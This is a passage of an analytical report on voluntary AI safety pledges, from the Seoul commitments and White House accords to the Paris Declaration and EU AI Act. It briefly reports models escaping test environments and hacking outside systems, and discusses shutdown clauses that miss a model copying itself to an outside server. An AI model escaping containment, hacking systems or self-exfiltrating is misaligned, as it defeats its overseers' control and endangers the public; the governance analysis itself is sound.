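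OpenAI is also revising its rules just as they begin to apply. In August 2026 it said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's "critical" thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. The old framework evidently had some influence on the company, but OpenAI alone will decide whether the new one is stricter.

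### Clauses that depend on rivals

The Seoul promise to stop has no exception for competitors' actions, but some companies' frameworks do. Williams and Freund trace the history of Anthropic's exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The much broader 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic would also have pressed the US government to regulate.

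OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to the new framework.

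OpenAI's conditions make its clause considerably safer than an unconditional right to copy competitors, but the danger grows if every company adopts such a clause. When one developer drops a safeguard, a second may loosen its own in response, and a third can then cite both as justification. The least careful company ends up influencing the standards of all the others, including those that would rather have kept their promises.

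Since February 2026 Anthropic's clauses have worked in the opposite direction. The company starts from a lower level of protection and promises more in certain circumstances. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

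None of these promises requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, the situation that most worries supporters of a binding rule. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

It is hard to say whether the revision breaks the Seoul pledge. Anthropic can point to the sentence that lets its approach evolve, and it published its reasons. A critic could reply that the pledge lets a company change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but still commits it to stop when it fails to do so.

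On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on safeguards, though it had no duty to do so. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The decision came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates, and the company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A company can therefore be more cautious than its own rules require, at least when investors do not punish it.

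### The case for pledges like Seoul

Companies from six countries agreed to the same text, the Seoul commitments, on a single day. A treaty would have taken years, and a national statute could not have covered all of them. The number of companies with frameworks then rose from three to twelve. Some of them might have written one anyway, but the rush before the Paris summit suggests that many would have taken longer.

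Wildeford argues that voluntary rules also give legislators evidence about what works. Airlines adopted safety practices through their trade associations before American regulators made such practices compulsory. He adds that a pledge can gain some legal force through negligence law, because courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a danger, a developer that does not may find it harder to defend itself in court, even if it never signed a pledge.

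Williams and Freund say that the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The Seoul commitments were only partly responsible, since the three most influential frameworks predate them. In its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, the British government also promised binding requirements that would build on the Seoul commitments.

Many supporters of the pledge never expected it to be enough. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed it in the British government's announcement, but said it would obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures. Wildeford thinks competition will push companies to cut corners, and that AI may advance too quickly for customs to become law gradually, as they did in aviation. He points out that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons and removed the promise in 2025.

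Now that some of these laws exist, companies have begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its overall approach, including practices that go beyond the law and still rest only on the company's own promise.

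### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** There is none in law. The text describes its promises as voluntary, and no statute or treaty gives them force. A company that lied about keeping them might still break a law against deceiving the public.
2. **Precision.** The promise to publish a framework by the Paris summit was clear enough for anyone to see who had missed it. The promise to stop is only as precise as the thresholds that each company writes.
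3. **Who decides.** Each company judges its own compliance. The text asks it only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part.
4. **Consequences.** The text provides for no penalty, not even removal from the list of signatories. Bad publicity is the main cost, and it depends on groups such as METR keeping track.
5. **Leaving or rewriting.** A company can rewrite its framework alone, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. The text sets no notice period and no procedure for withdrawing.
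6. **Protection.** Signatories get no security against rivals who cheat and no antitrust exemption. They may withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do them harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the risk from rivals themselves, by making some of their promises depend on what other developers do.

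## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, before Seoul, President Biden's White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), and to tell one another and governments what they learned about risks. They would protect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unreleased models, since a thief needs only the weights to copy a model. They would also reward outsiders who found vulnerabilities, help people recognise AI-generated content, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to study risks to society and to apply AI to problems such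 as climate change and cancer.

The first seven companies limited the pledge to models more powerful than any then available, so a company might have had no obligations for a new model slightly less powerful than GPT-4. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place because they were the companies' own promises, which a president could not repeal.

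### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the first thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven for each, and took the wording from the pledge. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

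A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. The researchers read blog posts, research papers, model documentation and company policies published by 31 December 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports. They scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

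The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, or four points, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and had signed in the first round. They also have the most staff to write such documents, so it is hard to tell whether membership or early signing affected their scores.

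Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The three indicators covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept any of the others in private and still scored zero. This matters most for model weights, because a detailed account of how a company guards them could help a thief. Wang and colleagues also thought the commitment on weights was a poor fit for signatories that mostly do not develop models.

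The scores could also be too generous. "Advance privacy" is such a broad aim that almost any large technology company could produce a document to satisfy it. A company may also get a point for red-teaming it would have done anyway, so the scores can't show whether the pledge changed anything. The 53% average is therefore better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of how far they complied.

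The researchers defended their method by arguing that companies control their own scores, since they choose what to publish. They put much of the blame on the design of the pledge, because the White House had created no way to monitor it. They recommended that future commitments state what counts as fulfilling them, suit the kind of company making them, and let the public check the results. For example, a company might publish a report after six months on what it had done about each promise.

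### The accord of September 2026

The next White House pledge met these recommendations only in part. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Every company except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon, which were in the first group that year, did not sign the accord.

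Trump published the pledge, one page of text and one of signatures, on his social network, Truth Social. The meeting followed calls from within the industry to slow frontier development and a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

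- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
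- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Suppose a developer tests each model for how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. That test is an internal control. The internal team would check that staff had run it on every model, and the outside auditor would judge whether it could detect a dangerous one. If the auditor thought the test could not, the auditor would tell the directors directly, making the problem harder for the chief executive to hide.

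Large American companies already check their accounts in a similar way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of independent directors. But an accounting firm applies standards that its client did not write, and investors can read its opinion. Under the accord, each company designs its own controls and hires its own auditor, and the reports go to its own board. A weak test might pass such an audit simply by working as the company intended.

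The accord is also narrower than earlier pledges. None of its four layers requires a company to delay or withhold a model, whereas the Seoul commitments require this when a company cannot keep risks below its thresholds. Nor does any layer specifically address the theft of model weights, the area where companies had shown the least evidence of keeping their 2023 promises.

### What "morally binding" means

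Trump told reporters that the agreement was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Semafor later called it "nonbinding" in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, since a promise may create a moral duty without a legal one.

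A pledge adds to a company's moral duties. An AI company ought to avoid endangering the public whether or not it signs anything, but without a pledge it has no particular duty to do so by hiring an outside auditor or setting up a board committee. Once it has promised to do both, it can no longer answer critics by saying that it prefers to manage the risk in its own way.

It is less clear to whom the companies owe this duty. A promiser normally owes a promise to the person who received it, and that person can insist on it or waive it. If the companies made their promise to Trump, he could privately release any of them. If they made it to one another, the six could agree to drop it. In either case, the public, whom a dangerous model would harm, would have no standing to object.

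The accord's closing lines support a broader reading, that the companies are making a promise to the public at large. In a translation published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *特朗普给AI立规矩* (2026), the companies call the controls and audits vital to a safe future for everyone, and each commits itself to them whether or not anyone requires it to. On that reading, neither a president nor a rival company could excuse a signatory from keeping the promise.

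If the companies owe the promise to the public, anyone may demand that they keep it, but this moral demand has no legal force. A journalist can ask a company to name its auditor, customers can leave, and employees can resign in protest, but none of them can ask a court to order an audit.

The White House has more influence over companies than these critics do, because the federal government buys AI and can make life difficult for companies in many other ways. A company might therefore hire an auditor mainly to stay on good terms with the administration. Like the victim of Hart's gunman, it would be obliged to comply without having a legal obligation to do so.

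Trump also compared the document to "a constitution", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The comparison is poor because a constitution consists largely of Hart's secondary rules, and the accord has almost none. The closest is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which leaves them to write the rules meant to restrain them.

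### Why a president's signature does not make it law

A president's signature turns a bill into law only after both houses of Congress have passed it. Congress had not voted on the accord, so no American court would recognise it as a statute.

A president can also sign executive orders, which mostly direct federal agencies and must rest on a power that the Constitution or a statute provides. Trump signed one on 29 September, the same day as the accord, directing agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The companies still had no legal duty to carry out their safety promises.

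The accord is not a treaty either, because companies are not states. It might conceivably be a contract, since six companies exchanged promises, but American courts look for signs that the parties meant to be legally bound. The president answered "morally" when asked whether the agreement was binding, which is fairly good evidence that they did not. The wording would also give a judge little to enforce, because it leaves open what counts as an adequate internal control or a sufficiently independent auditor.

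### A start, or a substitute for law

Several people involved presented the accord as a first step. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies would do more, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, used almost the same words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

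The accord is consistent with both attitudes. Its signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but did not specify a date or an event that would lead to this.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a qualified welcome. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

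Supporters can also point out that the alternative may have been no federal rule. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

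Trump's reason for leaving companies to police themselves was that models are complex and very hard for outsiders to examine. That is an odd argument for an accord that relies on an outside auditor to do much of the examining. If an outside auditor can examine the models, a government inspector presumably could too, and if no outsider can, the audit, one of the accord's four layers, is worth little.

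Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, rejected the whole approach, telling ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure". Social media companies had offered to police themselves a decade earlier, and she blamed their unchecked power for innumerable harms since. Khan wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

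The record of the 2023 commitments supports Khan only in part. The commitments did not fail completely, since the leading developers could document well over half of what they had promised. But nobody outside the companies could tell whether they had kept the rest, and no company was penalized for a low score.

OpenAI's recent history is more troubling for the accord. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is not much use if executives can ignore it, so the board committee sensibly gives the people who find a fault a route around management. Whether it works will depend on how independent the directors are. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board.

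### What the companies have done since

The accord had no deadlines at first. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, and on 3 December its leaders met the six companies and agreed on some deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines from a White House statement. The statement gives Musk's company as SpaceX, while the September reports gave it as xAI.

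| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

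These dates are an improvement because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are also the main sign of compliance so far. As of the first week of December, none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too early to say whether any company had kept its pledge.

The timetable has some weak points. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so an auditor may begin with little to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies also only have to "aim" to hold a board meeting by the set date, so they could miss it without breaking their promise.

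At the December meeting, the White House asked the companies for dates and got them, which Biden's White House never did for most of the 2023 commitments. But it relied on persuasion, and the pledges remain voluntary. If a later administration lost interest, the companies would answer mainly to their critics.

### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** Neither pledge has a source in law. Congress enacted neither of them, and "morally binding" describes a duty that courts do not enforce. A company that lied about its audits could still break a law against deceiving the public.
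2. **Precision.** The 2023 commitments were so loosely worded that researchers had to devise their own criteria for fulfilment. The accord is clear about which teams and committees a company should have, but vague about what their work must achieve. The December deadlines made parts of it easy to check.
3. **Who decides.** In 2023 nobody had this job. Under the accord an outside auditor assesses each company's controls, but the company chooses the auditor and its own board receives the findings. The federal task force can ask about progress and has no power under the accord to rule on a breach.
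4. **Consequences.** Neither pledge carries a penalty. A company that breaks one risks bad publicity and, since 2026, the displeasure of the White House.
5. **Leaving or rewriting.** A company can abandon either pledge without breaking the law. Each signatory to the accord can also change its own controls, and the six companies develop any shared standards themselves.
6. **Protection.** The companies get no security against a rival that signs and then cheats. They have also agreed to meet as competitors and set common standards, without an antitrust exemption to cover what they decide there. They may hope that the accord will put off stricter rules, but its closing lines leave Congress and the regulators free to write them.

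## The Paris Declaration of November 2026, signed by states and companies

On 9 November 2026, heads of state and government and the chief executives of AI companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting, and about 50 people took part in Paris or by video. The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to accept responsibility according to their role, and to share information about serious incidents.

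Governments as well as companies made promises in the Paris Declaration, whereas only companies did in the Seoul commitments and the White House pledges. Written promises between states may amount to a treaty, which would legally bind at least the states.

### Who signed, and who stayed out

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same names. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), appeared a day after the meeting and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom,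 but omits Sakana AI.

According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements, and this probably explains the three extra states. It doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing, though the company may have withdrawn or been left off by mistake. The safest count is therefore nine states and at least nine companies. Canada also lists four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation LawZero, while the Dutch copy lists none.

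Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed even though the US government did not. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are not named as either signatories or non-signatories.

The declaration's wording varies between copies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian copy does not.

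### How to tell a treaty from a declaration

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. A state cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its national law.

Companies cannot become parties to a treaty in this sense just by signing alongside a government. In 1952 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, considered an oil concession that Iran had granted to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between itself and Iran. The court disagreed because Britain was not a party to the concession, and treated it as a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

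The nine states could still have made a treaty among themselves, inside a document that companies also signed, if they intended to create legal duties. The ICJ judges intention mainly from the text and the circumstances in which it was written. In the 1978 Aegean Sea case, it said that a joint press communiqué could be an international agreement, but found that this one had not committed Greece and Turkey to go to court.

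The same approach surprised Bahrain in *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994). The two countries had long disputed some islands and their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. In December 1990 the three foreign ministers signed minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes reaffirmed what the parties had agreed earlier, gave the Saudi mediation until the following May, and allowed the parties to take the dispute to the ICJ after that. Qatar did so in July 1991.

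Bahrain replied that the minutes merely recorded negotiations. Its foreign minister said he had never meant to sign a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to make one about territory that took effect immediately. The court held that the minutes were binding because they listed commitments that the parties had accepted. The minister had signed such a text, so he could not say later that he had intended only a political understanding.

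Bahrain also signed the Paris Declaration, and a lawyer could make a similar case against it on the basis of that text. The declaration lists commitments, uses the words "we commit" and "we agree", and carries the names of heads of state and government, who can bind their countries without special authorisation. The title "declaration" doesn't settle whether the text is binding.

The evidence against a treaty is much stronger, though, and the Paris Declaration is almost certainly a political declaration. States that make a treaty normally agree on one authentic text and set out how it enters into force and how a party may leave. The Paris signatories did none of this, and they left at least two versions in circulation. The Élysée filed its copy under press releases, and the Dutch foreign ministry published its own as a "diplomatic statement". The text mostly refers to the governments as "policy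 makers", alongside researchers and developers, who cannot make treaties. The Doha minutes dealt with a definite step, going to court after a set date, while most of the Paris promises concern arrangements that the signatories have yet to design.

### When one state's promise binds it

A state can also bind itself through its own public statements. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The following year the French president and several ministers announced publicly that France would hold no more atmospheric tests after the 1974 series. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the court held that these statements legally bound France, even though nobody had accepted them and France had received nothing in return. Because Australia and New Zealand now had what they had sought, the court found that there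 was nothing left to decide.

The court required a public statement and an intention to be bound, and said that judges should read such statements narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. It was stricter in a 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told a journalist that his country would accept a mediation commission's decision about the border. The judges held that this did not bind Mali, partly because the two states could have made an ordinary agreement. France could not easily have done so in 1974, because it was addressing the whole world.

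The strongest candidate for a binding commitment in the Paris Declaration is policy makers' promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. Leaders made it publicly and in their official roles, which supports treating it as binding. But it names no institution or date, and the governments were already negotiating a joint text, so they could have made a treaty if they had wanted to be bound. A court would probably treat it as a political promise, like the rest of the declaration.

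Under the doctrine in *Nuclear Tests*, states can take on duties under international law by unilateral declaration, but companies cannot. A chief executive may announce a shutdown policy as publicly and sincerely as a president announces the end of nuclear testing, but whether the announcement has any legal effect depends on national law, such as contract law or the laws against deceiving the public.

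### What the clauses would require

The declaration's strictest wording applies to all signatories, who "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". "Competent national authorities" set or recognise these standards and are to oversee compliance, with help from independent evaluators.

The promise adds little in countries where a regulator has already made a standard compulsory, because companies must follow it anyway. It adds more where an authority has only endorsed a standard, perhaps one from an industry body, because signatories can no longer dismiss it as optional. Where no authority has set or endorsed a standard, signatories have nothing to comply with.

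The Paris signatories rely on national standards, but one of them, Britain, is waiting for an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. New standards may soon close part of this gap. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and that the country's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion. If the British authorities formally recognised those standards, the Paris promise would cover them.

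It is also unclear which country's authorities count. OpenAI might say that its competent authority is American, and the United States made no promises in Paris. A French official could answer that a company that sells its models in France must meet the standards that apply there. The second reading fits the declaration's purpose better, but nobody is responsible for choosing between them.

The declaration's commitment to independent evaluation weakens as the text goes on. The sentence on strict compliance calls for such evaluation without qualification. In a later paragraph, developers promise to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", then "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Some flexibility is reasonable, because a model that only generates pictures may need less scrutiny than one that can break into computer networks. However,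 a developer that now gives outside testers a few days with a model before release could keep doing that and describe it as its existing practice.

The promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks has no such qualification. A company that found a dangerous ability and told nobody would plainly break this promise, but telling a government in confidence might be enough to keep it, since developers did not specify who should receive the information. The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They set no deadline, and apparently each signatory decides for itself what is sensitive.

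Other passages commit developers to little more than an opinion. Developers "recognize the importance" of internal governance that requires continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and protection for internal researchers, but a company with no monitoring could sincerely recognise that monitoring is important. The next sentence goes a little further, but only commits them to "working on" a clear governance structure. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but promise no particular countermeasure.

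The declaration is similarly tentative about incident reporting. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and say they are committed to early warning. But they see value only in "exploring whether" a new mechanism for cooperation would help, which falls far short of a duty to report an escaped model within a day.

The shutdown promise is more concrete. Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can stop "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. An inspector could check this by asking a company to demonstrate the mechanism. Covering internal use is also valuable because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it.

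The shutdown clause covers only operations within a developer's control, which is understandable, since no company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. But this excludes some of the worst cases, in which thieves copy a model's weights or a model copies itself to an outside server. It also excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers could have promised to prevent such a loss of control, but the clause does not require it. Nor does it specify when they must use the shutdown mechanism, so a company could install a working one and never use it.

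### Legal certainty and whistleblowers

Governments recognised a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They wanted to protect the people harmed and to offer AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Legal certainty doesn't require leniency, since a statute that made a developer pay for every cyberattack its model carried out would also provide it.

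The clause therefore gives companies no immunity and no cap on damages. At most, it points towards a protection that Fuller thought lawgivers owe, which is the chance to know a rule before being judged by it. Companies do not yet have that protection, because the governments recognised a need for clearer law but did not commit to passing any.

The signatories were firmer about whistleblowers, promising them channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. This protects employees, who did not sign the declaration, and it could make the other promises easier to check. The engineer who was supposed to run a test knows if the company skipped it, which outsiders can rarely tell.

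A government could open a confidential inbox within weeks, but it normally needs legislation to stop employers from dismissing or suing people who use it. France, Finland and the Netherlands already have to protect people who report breaches of EU law, so they may have less to do, although those protections may not cover reports of serious risks that break no law. Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI work in the United States, where the Paris promise gives them no protection.

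### Whether the declaration lacks teeth

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, complained that the declaration lacks force. The signatories indeed agreed on no shared limits to risk. CeSIA (2025) had already argued, in a press release for an international appeal for "red lines" in AI, that fragmented national efforts would not be enough and that only an international agreement could ensure safe development.

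CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, written before the Paris meeting, predicts that companies will abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles. It proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets safety standards for nuclear power and sends inspectors. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* points out that nobody may sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without certification by an outside body, while AI developers test their own models against risk limits they choose themselves.

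The declaration falls well short of these demands. It sets no common threshold at which a developer must stop, and it creates no inspectorate. Its call for independent evaluation partly addresses the complaint about self-testing, but the exceptions undo much of that improvement.

Macron presented the outcome more favourably, writing that everyone had made commitments on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* describes these as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He added that the commitment of each participant would guarantee safety. The signatories jointly argue that frontier models cross borders, that no state or company can manage the risks alone, and that some results on transparency and incident reporting cannot wait.

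Urgency is a good argument for a declaration, since a treaty would have taken much longer, as it would have at Seoul. The declaration also builds on earlier texts such as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which France declined to sign in September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. It therefore brought together governments that had recently disagreed about how to proceed.

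Macron's summary is more definite than the text it summarises. Developers did not promise an independent public assessment of every advanced model, and commitment can guarantee safety only if companies keep it even when that is expensive. CeSIA is right about the declaration as it stands. The declaration would gain some force if national authorities adopted demanding standards, but the power to punish a breach would then come from national laws.

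### The Dumfries House Principles

Less than a month later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. No state signed them. King Charles III had invited people from the industry and elsewhere to Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiation followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles.

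The developers undertake to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control of them. Other principles cover prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" in the talks.

LaCasse calls the binding nature of the principles unclear, but under the tests for treaties and state promises, they are almost certainly not binding in international law. The text is not a treaty because states did not conclude it, and a foundation cannot legislate for the companies that sign its draft. The King's involvement does not change this, because a British monarch cannot make a statute without Parliament. The principles could bind a company only through national law, for instance as a contract, and a promise to be prudent is too vague for a court to enforce easily.

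These principles are closer to ethics than the Paris Declaration is. An inspector can check whether a shutdown mechanism exists, but would struggle to check whether a company has respected human dignity. But Google and Nvidia, which did not sign the Paris Declaration, later signed these principles. They may have found the vaguer promises easier to accept, though the King's invitation may have mattered as much.

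### The six questions

1. **Source of the duty.** Neither text has one. The Paris Declaration is very probably not a treaty even between the states, and a company cannot bind itself under international law by a public promise. National standards that the declaration refers to may be binding for separate reasons.
2. **Precision.** Developers could clearly breach the Paris promises to disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms. Phrases such as "recognize the importance" leave almost nothing to breach, and the same goes for most of the Dumfries House Principles.
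3. **Who decides.** National authorities oversee compliance with their own standards. The signatories gave nobody the power to rule on the remaining Paris promises.
4. **Consequences.** The declaration carries no penalty. A government or company that ignores it risks criticism from the other signatories and from groups such as CeSIA.
5. **Leaving or rewriting.** The declaration has no notice period or procedure for withdrawal. A signatory can leave without committing a legal wrong, but cannot rewrite the joint text alone.
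6. **Protection.** Companies get a hope of clearer liability law and no security against rivals, several of which never signed. The declaration encourages them to share information about incidents with one another, but gives them no antitrust exemption. The clearest promise of protection goes to their employees.

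## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration, they already had legal duties in the European Union on many of the same matters. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. It lets companies use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they have done so.

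The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national parliaments having to pass laws to implement it. Its validity rests on a chain like the one Hart traced for the English by-law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gets its power to fine a developer from the Act. The EU's legislature got its power to pass the Act from the EU treaties, which the member states ratified.

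### The statutory duties

The Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a general-purpose AI model and puts it on the market. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives every provider four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the authorities on request. It must explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build the model into their own products. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

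Providers have further duties if their models pose systemic risk. The definition, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and can significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health or security. The Act as passed in 2024 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

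Developers of these models must notify the Commission. They must also test each model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists duties to report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the EU market as well as European ones. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so the authorities have someone to deal with. A foreign company can avoid most of these duties by not offering its models in the EU, but it would lose a very large market.

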